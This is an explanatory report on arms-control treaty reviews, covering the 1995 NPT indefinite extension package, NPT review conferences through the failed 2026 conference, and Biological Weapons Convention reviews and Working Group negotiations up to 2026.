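Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the three decisions and the resolution as a "package deal".

| Part | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Decision 1: stronger review process | A review conference every five years; preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it, covering substance as well as procedure; reviews that look forward as well as back |
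| Decision 2: principles and objectives | A test ban treaty by 1996; immediate talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons; "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals; international inspection of all of a non-nuclear state's nuclear material as a condition of new supplies |
| Decision 3: extension | The treaty continues indefinitely |
| Resolution on the Middle East | Support for a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; a call for every state in the region to join the treaty and accept inspections |

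The conference strengthened the review process, but it did not complete its ordinary review of the previous five years and produced no final declaration. The delegates could not agree on disarmament, and according to du Preez, key delegations had moved their most senior diplomats from the disarmament committee to Dhanapala's private talks.

### Whether the extension was conditional

Governments disagreed from the start about how the extension related to the conference's other decisions. Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", because the other decisions had made it possible to avoid a vote. Supporters of this reading also point out that the conference adopted the decisions on reviews and principles first, and that the preamble to the extension decision refers to both. Dhanapala (1996) wrote in *A Strengthened Review Process for the NPT* that the extension was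 indefinite but "most definitely not" unconditional.

The nuclear powers treat each decision as separate. Onderco and Nuti found that these states prioritized avoiding any appearance of conditionality when the parties drafted the package. The nuclear powers have the better legal case. Dhanapala had described the extension as legally binding and the decisions on reviews and principles as politically binding, and under Graham's reading of Article X(2), the conference had no power to add conditions. South Africa, whose proposal inspired the package, had also rejected placing conditions on the treaty's future. Breaking a promise in the package therefore cannot make the treaty lapse.

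The case for a political link between the extension and the Middle East resolution is stronger. Dhanapala and Rydell believe that the conference would not have adopted the extension without a vote if the dispute over the Middle East had remained unresolved. But Onderco and Nuti conclude that the treaty would have become permanent even without the resolution. The package may therefore have done less to make the treaty permanent than to avoid a vote, which gave the decision legitimacy. States that accepted the bargain can fairly accuse others of breaking it, but they can leave the treaty unilaterally only through its ordinary withdrawal clause.

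### Lost leverage and the risk of hedging

Critics of permanent extension argued that states without nuclear weapons were giving up their only means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. Malaysia's delegate called it a "carte blanche" for those powers, and Nigeria's said it removed the urge to negotiate quickly. Both wanted the treaty extended in 25-year periods, so that the parties could regularly judge whether the nuclear powers had met their obligations.

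The concessions of April 1995 suggest that the approaching decision gave non-nuclear states some influence. It is hard to say how much, because the Cold War had ended and the United States was already moving towards a test ban. To use that influence, these states also had to threaten a treaty that protected them. The Acronym Institute observed that they "simultaneously wanted and feared" this leverage.

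The alternatives to permanent extension would have left non-nuclear states with different amounts of leverage. Under Indonesia's proposal, the treaty would have continued unless a majority voted to stop it. Few governments would have believed that most non-nuclear states would do so, so the plan carried little risk but made for a weak threat. Requiring a vote in favour of each new period would have strengthened the threat but also increased the risk that the treaty would lapse. Du Preez points out that, with 25-year periods, the parties would have faced the next decision at the 2022 review conference, and doubts that they could have agreed. This may be too pessimistic, since that conference failed for lack of consensus and renewal would have needed only a majority. Still, the treaty's survival would have depended on a vote during the war in Ukraine.

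The claim that non-nuclear states lost their only leverage is therefore too strong. They gave up a collective legal power they could have used perhaps once in a generation, and at considerable risk to themselves. In return, they got more frequent meetings and agreed standards for criticising the nuclear powers, though there was no penalty for failing to meet those standards. Each state also kept its right to withdraw.

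Supporters of a permanent treaty feared what governments might do as an end date approached. Graham argued that a state expecting the treaty to end on a known date would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons immediately afterwards. Such preparation is a form of hedging, in which a state keeps to the treaty while shortening the time it would need to build a weapon. Hedging could spread, because a state that saw its neighbour preparing would have reason to prepare too.

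On Graham's reading, the treaty was never due to expire in 1995, so the 25-year clause is only a weak test of this argument. Membership grew from 140 when Graham wrote in 1989 to 178 at the conference. The approaching decision evidently did not drive states away, though the campaign for permanence brought in some of the new members. Permanence does not prevent hedging, because a government that worries about its neighbours can always prepare to use the withdrawal clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, two years before the extension decision, and then suspended it. But a fixed expiry date would release every party at once, so even governments that wanted to stay would have to plan for it.

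### What followed

Of the three disarmament measures in Decision 2, only the test ban had a deadline, and the nuclear powers met it. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and 141 countries had signed it by the time Dhanapala assessed the results. The deadline may have helped, but talks were already under way. France and China still carried out tests shortly after the 1995 conference, and the treaty has never entered into force.

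In an early assessment, Dhanapala found no comparable progress on weapons material or on further cuts in arsenals. Kimball and Rydell report that many suppliers ignored the rule on nuclear supplies after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India, which had never joined the treaty.

The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. A dispute between the United States and Egypt over the status of the 1995 resolution contributed to the failure of a preparatory meeting in 1998, and the issue has divided later review conferences.

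The parties made the NPT permanent in 1995 partly because of the nuclear powers' promises on disarmament. The Acronym Institute reported that by 1998 these powers seemed to regret having agreed to so much and were resisting new ways of holding them to it. The United States and Russia later reduced their arsenals, but through bilateral treaties. The last of these, New START, had just expired when du Preez warned in March 2026 that some states might consider leaving the NPT.

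## Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences, 1975 to 2026

The parties to the NPT have held eleven review conferences and adopted a final document by consensus at only four. The table includes the 1995 conference, where they made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a review of the previous five years.

| Year | Outcome document | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | States recorded their reservations instead of blocking the president's text |
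| 1980 | None | Complaints that the nuclear powers had not disarmed |
| 1985 | Final declaration | The parties agreed to record their disagreement over a nuclear test ban |
| 1990 | None | The test ban; a group led by Mexico rejected wording that the United States insisted on |
| 1995 | No final declaration; three decisions and a resolution | The extension of the treaty |
| 2000 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | Ambiguous wording that all sides could accept |
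| 2005 | None | Whether the steps of 2000 still counted; the Middle East; procedure |
| 2010 | Final document with a 64-point action plan | The parties agreed on future action and left the review of the past to the president |
| 2015 | None | A proposed conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | None | Wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | A sentence on Iran, among other disputes |

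Some of the successes were partial. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, counts only the 2000 document as a comprehensive consensus without caveats. In 1985, states were so plainly split over a test ban that one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus".

International tension is a poor predictor of which conferences succeed. Hartwell and Spilman note that the 2005 conference failed although it had seemed likely to succeed easily, while the 2022 conference came close to success after seeming hopeless. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, but the Soviet Union supported a commitment to negotiate a test ban and the United States resisted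 one. Shared goals for the conference seem to have mattered more than the general state of relations between the two governments.

### The 2000 practical steps and the 2010 action plan

Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, commits the parties to negotiate in good faith but sets out no programme. In 2000 they agreed on one, known as the 13 practical steps. The nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The parties also called for the test ban treaty to enter into force soon, a halt to test explosions until then, and a treaty within five years to end production of nuclear material for weapons. The United States and Russia were to preserve their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and all disarmament was to be irreversible.

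According to UNIDIR, observers already thought the prospects were bleak because the wording hid deep differences. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and several nuclear powers disavowed the steps at the 2005 conference. The test ban has still not entered into force, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Negotiations on nuclear material have been stalled for decades. The halt to testing has lasted best. None of the five nuclear powers has openly tested a weapon since the 1990s, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies.

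The 2010 action plan reaffirmed the 13 steps and added measures on non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. It also endorsed a 2012 conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but that conference never took place. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up a different conference on the subject. Israel has declined to take part in it. It had held six sessions by 2025, according to *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) by Tariq Rauf, a former Canadian delegate who helped draft the strengthened review process of 1995.

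The United States and Russia cut their deployed forces after 2010 under New START, but they had signed that treaty before that year's conference opened. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) observes that global reductions have since stagnated and that all the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. The nuclear powers mostly carried out disarmament they had already begun, and it is hard to name a major cut they made because of either document.

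### Why a conference that can vote does not

The draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) allow a two-thirds majority to adopt a text without consensus, and they exclude abstentions from the count. About 130 states took part in 2026. In a conference of 130, a bare majority of 66 could have adopted a document over the opposition of 33 if the other 31 had abstained.

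The timetable makes it hard to hold a vote. Besides the 48-hour delay before a vote on substance, delegates normally need 24 hours with a new proposal before they can discuss it. In 2026, the last draft appeared the night before the conference closed. To vote on the final day, delegates would have had to raise the matter two days earlier, before that draft existed. Negotiators who seek consensus until the end leave no time for a vote.

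The parties avoid votes for reasons other than the risk that outvoted nuclear powers would disregard the result. Consensus decisions are harder to reopen, since a conference can do so only by consensus, while a two-thirds majority is enough to reopen a voted decision. Many governments can also imagine being in the minority next time. Habit is probably another reason. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes many areas of the review process as running simply on established practice.

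Requiring consensus gives each government a veto. Hartwell and Spilman point out that it also leads delegates to spend most of their time on a single all-or-nothing document instead of narrower agreements that might have survived.

### Three failures in a row

The 2015 conference had to take up the Middle East meeting that was planned for 2012 but never held. None of its three main committees agreed on a report, and the president produced a complete draft only on the final day. The United States rejected it over a new plan for the Middle East meeting. Some observers thought the draft was so unpopular that it would have failed even without that dispute.

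The pandemic delayed the next conference from 2020 to 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine and seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Delegates again saw a draft only in the last week. It ran to 289 paragraphs and had little on disarmament, but most states were ready to accept it for the sake of the treaty. Russia demanded late changes to the wording about the plant and, according to SIPRI, blocked agreement even though the others were evidently willing.

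Opposition was more widespread in 2026. The United States and Iran were deadlocked over Iran's nuclear programme, Russia objected to wording on Ukraine and North Korea, and the five nuclear powers together resisted new disarmament commitments. China and the United States also argued over whose arsenal was the problem.

All three conferences thus broke down over a regional conflict that the delegates had no power to settle. Chatham House concludes that review conferences cannot be the main forum for judging active crises. That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because delegates reviewing a treaty on nuclear proliferation can hardly ignore a member that inspectors have found in breach, or the bombing of sites that those inspectors were monitoring.

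### How the 2026 draft shrank

Do Hung Viet, the conference president and Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations, tried to avoid the last-minute rush of earlier years by circulating a draft in the second week. The main committees were supposed to refine it. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how delegations instead proposed a large number of amendments based on their national positions.

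On 18 May, Viet tried going through the second revision in order, but after two full sessions delegates had not finished commenting on the preamble. Hassan Elbahtimy, who followed the conference in New York, blames this method because governments trade concessions on different subjects, and they cannot do that if they have to settle each paragraph before seeing the next. Viet moved the talks behind closed doors on 19 May.

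| Draft | Circulated | Notable contents and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero | 6 May | Noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities |
| Revision 1 | 13 May | Dropped the reference to those attacks |
| Revision 2 | 17 May | Included appeals to respect New START's limits and keep nuclear weapons under human control |
| Revision 3 | Night of 20 May | Dropped both appeals; added the sentence on Iran and public questioning of the nuclear powers |
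| Revision 4 | Night of 21 May | Dropped North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia safety principles and nuclear sharing; moved the questioning into private |

Viet counted four versions when he closed the conference, apparently leaving out Draft Zero.

The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs, the ones that contain commitments, down from 93 in the second. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that the drafters had replaced appeals for concrete measures to prevent nuclear war, such as lower alert levels, with an invitation to "explore voluntary measures". According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft affirmed that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. By the third revision, the drafters had removed this principle, which mattered to critics of the 1995 extension.

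The disarmament section was weakened most. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reports that the nuclear powers forced out every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called on them to hold a "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". However, non-nuclear states kept a passage on the need for the nuclear powers to ratify the test ban treaty, despite American opposition.

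### The last day

Delegations received the fourth revision around midnight, at the start of Friday 22 May. Elbahtimy (2026) recounts in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that Viet had given up trying to find wording for several disputes and had removed the paragraphs. One called for the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, and another recalled five principles that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had proposed for keeping the Zaporizhzhia plant safe. Arms Control Today attributes both deletions to apparent Russian objections and reports that European states, Japan and South Korea were very unhappy.

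A third deleted paragraph had noted only that discussion continued on nuclear sharing, under which the United States stations nuclear weapons in allied countries, and extended deterrence, its promise to defend allies with such weapons. Rauf writes that the deletion pleased nobody, because opponents of these arrangements saw an attempt to erase the subject and supporters lost even a mild acknowledgement.

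Only one paragraph was still in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Iran had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT, so the sentence would have added little to its legal obligations. The argument was over naming Iran alone. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence and rejected any condemnation of the attacks. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the attacks mentioned. It had complained when the first revision dropped the mention of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026).

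A transcript in the UN's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026) shows delegates approving the procedural report section by section at the morning meeting. Viet then told them that the fourth revision would not win consensus and suspended the meeting for more consultations. He tried changing the disputed wording and reordering paragraphs, but by about 4.30 p.m. he had concluded that nothing would satisfy both sides.

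The conference resumed around five o'clock. Viet announced that the parties could not reach agreement and that he would not put the document forward. The American representative said the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran's representative replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country and were now misusing the conference to distort reality.

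### Why the president did not table the text

When a president formally tables a draft, the conference has to decide on it. A government that has objected in private must then either let the text pass or block it publicly. The embarrassment of blocking it can change the government's mind, particularly if nearly all the others are willing to accept the draft. In 1995, even delegates who disliked the treaty's permanent extension stayed silent when the president, Jayantha Dhanapala, asked for objections.

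Viet expected Iran to block the draft if he presented it with the sentence on Iran, and the United States to block it if he softened that sentence. In a UN (2026) news video, he said he could present a text that "country A" would block or a slightly altered one that "country B" would block. His choice of wording would have determined which country took the blame, and he told reporters that he had wanted to stay neutral. Rauf reports that China may have suggested withholding the text.

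By not putting the draft up for adoption, Viet spared both governments public embarrassment, which is almost the only penalty for blocking consensus, and gave up the chance to find out whether either was bluffing. Russia's delegate regretted that the draft had not come up for adoption. But forcing a decision works best against a lone objector when the conference badly wants the document, and few delegations wanted this one. Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Viet said it would be inaccurate to claim that everything except one paragraph had been agreed, so other objections might well have followed.

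### Attempts to reform the reviews

BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) sums up the 1995 bargain as "permanence with accountability". One way to hold the nuclear powers to account is to have each submit a national report on its arsenal, policies and progress on disarmament. These reports are of limited use if nobody can question the states that submit them, and reformers have concentrated on this weakness.

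The 2022 conference failed to agree on a document but set up a working group on strengthening the review process. That effort produced no agreement in time for 2026. The last preparatory meeting, in spring 2025, ended without recommendations or a decision on reform, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

The most concrete proposal, in Viet's third revision, was for each of the five nuclear powers to face a session on its report at every review conference, with United Nations staff collecting questions from other governments beforehand. The fourth revision limited the sessions to the next review cycle, made them private and dropped the word "interactive". The new wording probably excluded civil society and international organisations.

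Even this weaker version might have been worth having. After Viet withheld the full document, the United States proposed adopting the document's seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia rejected this, and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Chatham House also lists Iran as an opponent. Viet found no consensus, so the proposal failed.

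Delegates also disagreed about the date of the next conference. The parties had shortened the previous cycle to four years to recover some of the time lost to the pandemic. Viet offered them a choice between another short cycle, ending in 2030, and the usual five years, ending in 2031, each with three preparatory meetings. The Netherlands, speaking for about 30 other states, proposed a conference in 2030 with only two, according to the UN transcript for 21 May. Its delegate argued that this would restore the schedule and leave 2027 free for preparation.

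Rauf condemned the plan as an underhand attempt to rewrite the 1995 decision on preparatory meetings. He suspected that European governments wanted less scrutiny of nuclear sharing, but he gave no direct evidence, and the wish to make up for pandemic delays is enough to explain the plan. His practical objection is stronger, since dropping a meeting would have left less time to examine the nuclear powers' reports. Elbahtimy was surprised that the sponsors had proposed the plan without first checking whether it had support. On the final morning, the conference decided to meet next in New York in 2031, with preparatory meetings from 2028 to 2030.

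Reformers therefore have to seek consensus, like everyone else at these conferences. Delegates could arguably treat the date of a conference or the format of a discussion as procedural and decide it by simple majority, but they seek consensus on those matters too.

### Whether the treaty needs an outcome document

On the opening day of the 2026 conference, Viet said he would not call it a success without an outcome document. After it ended without one, he called the third failure disastrous for the regime. Hartwell and Spilman had argued before the conference that this standard was too crude. The parties could instead adopt a short declaration, a few separate decisions, or a document that recorded where they disagreed. The parties had used versions of all these before. The 1995 conference, the most consequential of all, would count as a failure if the test were a final declaration.

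The treaty's daily operation hardly depends on the outcome documents of review conferences. Non-nuclear states remain legally bound not to acquire weapons, and international inspectors work under separate agreements that do not lapse when a conference fails. No state has announced its withdrawal since North Korea in 2003. Military attacks and disputes over access, rather than failed conferences, have badly disrupted inspections in Iran.

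The most obvious loss is new commitments. The parties have not agreed on a new programme since 2010, and the next cannot come until 2031 at the earliest. How much this matters depends on what they would otherwise have agreed. Kimball regrets a missed opportunity but acknowledges that the 2026 draft contained no specific or time-bound disarmament commitments. Wan doubts that any outcome document would have addressed the fundamental problems, but he still worries that the parties can no longer produce a plan of action.

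States can also pursue new commitments in other forums, which lets the majority escape a veto but does not bring in the governments whose weapons are at issue. Ideas from the failed 1990 conference contributed to a later agreement that gave nuclear inspectors wider powers. In 2017, two years after another failure, 122 states voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It now has 99 parties, none of them a nuclear power. After the 2026 result, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can create new mandates.

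The effect on pressure to comply is harder to judge. Hartwell and Spilman warn that, without a new document, older promises become easier to contest over time. Yet a weak document can also reduce pressure. Rauf found that the late drafts of 2026 no longer "reaffirmed" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but only "recalled" them. Had the conference adopted that wording, the nuclear powers could have cited it as the latest consensus. Because the conference did not adopt it, the stronger texts of 2000 and 2010 are still the most recent ones that everyone accepted. For non-nuclear states that care mainly about disarmament, having no new document may have been better than having this one.

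Elbahtimy calls such reasoning "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from political authority and continued support as well as its legal text, and that three failures have exposed disagreement about what the NPT is for. The Swedish diplomat Henrik Salander was more cautious in a forecast for the European Leadership Network after the 2015 conference. He thought the failure would probably not damage the treaty in the short term but might in the longer term, and that a second failure in a row would make all multilateral work on nuclear weapons much harder.

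Salander's forecast fits what has happened since, but it is hard to prove. The war in Ukraine, the attacks on Iran and the end of New START would have weakened confidence in the treaty even if every conference had adopted a document, and they also made agreement less likely. The failures of 1980 and 1990 did no obvious lasting harm, but both times the parties reached a major agreement at the next conference, and they have not reached one since 2010.

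## Biological Weapons Convention reviews and the work between them

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas nuclear inspectors carry on working under separate agreements when an NPT review conference fails. The convention's parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that they comply and no standing organisation like the one that serves the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union exploited this weakness by secretly running a vast weapons programme after it joined.

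A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, as UNODA explains. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry.

The parties have therefore relied on review conferences to make up for what the treaty lacks. Article XII, reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires a review to check that the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised" and to take account of new science. The parties have since decided to meet for this purpose at least every five years.

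### How reviews kept the ban up to date

Article I of the treaty covers every biological agent and toxin, however it is made, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, instead of listing banned germs. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that it extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. When genetic engineering arrived, the parties only had to agree that the ban applied and did not have to amend the treaty.

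The parties clarified the scope of Article I in a series of declarations. In 1980 they declared it broad enough to cover recent scientific developments. In 1986 they named genetic engineering and biotechnology, and in 1996 they added applications of genome studies. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, but NTI notes that the parties reaffirmed in the 1996 declaration that use also violates the treaty. Such declarations can count as subsequent agreements on the treaty's meaning under the Vienna Convention.

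Even when governments agree that the ban covers every new technique, they still have to work out which techniques to worry about. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), many parties think a brief look at science every five years is too little. The report gives the example of CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, which people came to see differently within a few years of its wider use.

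Reviews also produced the treaty's only regular exchange of information. In 1986 the parties agreed on confidence-building measures, annual forms in which governments report on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They expanded the forms in 1991 to include past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, and revised them again in 2011. The measures are politically binding, but governments face no penalty for ignoring them, and no one routinely checks their reports.

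A few dozen states a year submitted forms in the 1990s, and the number passed 70 in the 2010s. In recent years roughly half of the parties have submitted them. The forms have occasionally revealed something important, as in 1992, when Russia used its declaration to acknowledge the Soviet weapons programme. Western governments considered the account incomplete but had no means under the treaty of checking it.

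| Review | Declaration on the treaty's articles | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Yes | Confirmation that the ban covers new science |
| 1986 | Yes | Confidence-building measures |
| 1991 | Yes | Wider measures; an expert study of verification |
| 1996 | Yes | Confirmation that use violates the treaty |
| 2001–02 | No | First intersessional programme |
| 2006 | Yes | A small support unit; a second programme |
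| 2011 | Yes | Revised forms; a database for offers of assistance; a third programme |
| 2016 | Yes | Annual meetings, with their content left undecided |
| 2022 | No | The Working Group on strengthening the treaty |

### The verification protocol and its collapse in 2001

The 1991 review set up a group of experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that some of them, used together, could help. A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The 1996 review asked it to finish before the next review conference, in 2001.

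By spring 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, including some biodefence sites, and created an international organisation whose inspectors would visit declared sites and investigate suspected breaches. Delegates still disagreed about how intrusive the visits should be and about export controls, which many developing countries saw as an unfair barrier to peaceful technology.

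The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect, because a weapons programme can be hidden in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. He also argued that inspections could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. The United States feared that the protocol would weaken export controls too, and said that further redrafting could not solve these problems.

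Supporters of the protocol thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to clear up suspicions, though they had never expected it to catch every violator. The American argument about detection was strong against a claim of reliable verification, but much weaker against this modest one. Some other governments also had serious objections, but the American rejection meant they did not have to press them.

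The review conference opened in November 2001. Delegates had drafted much of a final declaration when, on the last day, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Many other governments still hoped to revive the talks. With no prospect of consensus, Tóth, who also presided over the review, suspended the conference for a year.

States parties never formally closed the Ad Hoc Group. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) still specifies that creating a new working group does not replace the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate. That mandate remains in place because ending it would also require consensus, although no negotiations have taken place under it for more than two decades.

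### Meetings without the power to decide

When the conference resumed in November 2002, delegates adopted a modest plan prepared by Tóth, which became the treaty's first intersessional programme. Each year from 2003 to 2005, experts met for two weeks and government representatives for one to discuss topics chosen in advance. The topics were national laws and the security of dangerous pathogens in 2003, disease surveillance and responses to suspected attacks in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005.

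The annual meetings had a mandate to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action". They could not adopt new commitments and reported to the next review conference, which alone could decide on further action. This restriction made the programme acceptable to the United States, which could attend without risking a return to the protocol. Supporters of a protocol could accept the programme as better than nothing.

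The 2006 and 2011 reviews renewed the format. The 2006 review also agreed to create the Implementation Support Unit, which began with three staff. According to SIPRI, the unit is based in the UN disarmament office in Geneva and helps with meetings, membership and the exchange of forms. The 2011 programme kept cooperation, science and national laws on the agenda every year, so delegates no longer had to leave a subject after one discussion.

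The achievements of these programmes are hard to measure. Delegates compared laws, laboratory rules and training, and public health officials and scientists met diplomats they would otherwise never have dealt with. Many countries adopted legislation against biological weapons during this period, but a 2004 Security Council resolution had separately required this, so the meetings were only partly responsible. The assistance database was less successful, and several delegations have called it underused.

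At the 2016 review, most parties wanted a stronger programme of work between reviews, with more regular attention to science, but Iran wanted to return to negotiations on a binding protocol and would not accept the proposals. The conference agreed on little more than annual meetings and left the first of them, in December 2017, to decide the rest of the programme. That meeting adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020, with five separate expert meetings each year.

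An annual meeting had thus decided something that a review conference could not. It could do so because the review had delegated that one task to it and a year of consultations had made agreement easier. The expert meetings that followed had no comparable authority. In 2022 the BWC Review Conference regretted that the parties had reached no consensus on the experts' deliberations or any possible outcomes.

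### What survived in 2022

The pandemic delayed the ninth review until November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A committee went through the treaty article by article over eleven meetings but did not reach consensus. On the final day, the conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether delegates could accept the draft declaration. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes many minutes of near silence before Russia said it could not.

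Bencini dropped the declaration and kept the plan for future work, which the conference adopted that evening. Richard Guthrie, who has written the CBW Events reports since 2006, calls this "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral". The parties removed whatever they could not agree on, then passed the hardest questions to a new Working Group.

The group still had a broader mandate than the intersessional meetings before it. Bencini later said that it had ended a deadlock of 21 years by putting verification back on the agenda. Its job was to develop "specific and effective measures", including possible legally binding ones, on seven topics:

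- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness for an attack
- organisation, institutions and finance

The review conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and the other to support cooperation. It gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group could make recommendations by consensus, but only the next review conference, or an earlier special conference, could act on them.

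### The two mechanisms and a new round of talks on verification

Many developing countries care most about cooperation, because Article X gives parties a right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Western governments have put more effort into science advice. Negotiators have treated the mechanisms for cooperation and science advice as a pair, and have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

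Under the draft, the science mechanism would have a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts. Temporary groups could study particular subjects. The Review Group would report to the parties every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Annual reports would largely solve the problem of reviewing fast-moving science only twice a decade, provided governments could act on them.

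The cooperation mechanism would have an advisory group, a small steering group and a trust fund for projects such as training and laboratory improvements. Delegates first discussed financing the fund through compulsory contributions, but later moved to voluntary ones to make agreement easier. They then argued about who could contribute. The Netherlands indicated that it would probably not contribute if the European Union, which is not a party to the treaty, was barred from doing so. The United States objected to wording that would allow donations from outside the treaty.

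The next review conference would create another working group to handle verification. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), Guthrie describes a plan for 20 days of meetings a year, or 80 days before the following review. Substantive negotiations might begin only after that. He cites estimates that this phase would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget.

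During 2024, supporters of the two mechanisms proposed a special conference in 2025 to adopt them without waiting for the rest of the package. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December 2024 session, arguing that the group's mandate did not allow it. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, submitted a paper arguing that the mandate did allow it, but the group decides by consensus, so they could not override Russia's objection.

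### Agreement by colour

The group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a rolling text in mid-2025 and turned it into a draft report. Green marked text that delegates had agreed in formal session, and yellow marked text agreed only in informal consultations. The rest was uncoloured, with disputed proposals in square brackets.

About 60% of the draft was green or yellow when the February 2026 session began, and 75% when it ended. By 18 August, 90.6% was green alone. When the August session closed on the 21st, 93.5% was green or yellow, according to a United Nations transcript. Meyer compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the hardest.

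These percentages make the group look closer to success than it was. They measure the amount of text, not its importance, so a page on training courses counts for more than a sentence on who can take decisions. Meyer had also kept three of the most divisive subjects out of the main discussions so that work on the rest could continue. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) lists them as the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and economic sanctions. Even the green text was provisional. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that governments had agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would later agree to the whole, and could withdraw their support if they did not.

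On the opening day in August, several delegations refused to confirm text they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what the point was of sending delegates to those talks, told everyone to go home and consider whether they were serious, and adjourned early. The negotiations made more progress when he divided the issues among small groups, though delegations with only one person present could not follow them all.

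### The objections of Iran and Russia

Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections, for different reasons. Iran has long wanted binding commitments and has insisted that the group treat all seven topics equally. It is also among the states that regard sanctions and export licence refusals as contrary to Article X. Exporting countries reply that they must be free to block sales that could help someone build a weapon. Guthrie considers this the hardest subject, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found it deeply contested after the August session.

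Russia's objections have been more about procedure. It has resisted letting observers address meetings, and in February 2026 it called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text, a description Meyer firmly rejected. In August it insisted on keeping a whole paragraph of the science annex in brackets because of its link to consensus. Russia seemed to Guthrie to be using procedure to prevent discussion of substance, though he admits that neither government's real aims are clear to outsiders. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and named this treaty specifically.

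The United States has also held up parts of the text. Besides its objections on donors, it opposed references to regional and gender balance among the experts and questioned wording on legally binding verification. On the last afternoon in August, Iran wanted the text to state that the cooperation group's advisers "will" report, the United States preferred "may", and the draft used "should". The vast majority of delegations supported the overall package, but two countries were not responsible for every delay.

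In all these disputes, states disagree about who should decide. Some want the annual meeting to oversee the mechanisms and take certain decisions, while others want to reserve that power for review conferences. Under the second approach, if a review conference failed to appoint the science committee, the appointment might have to wait five years for the next one.

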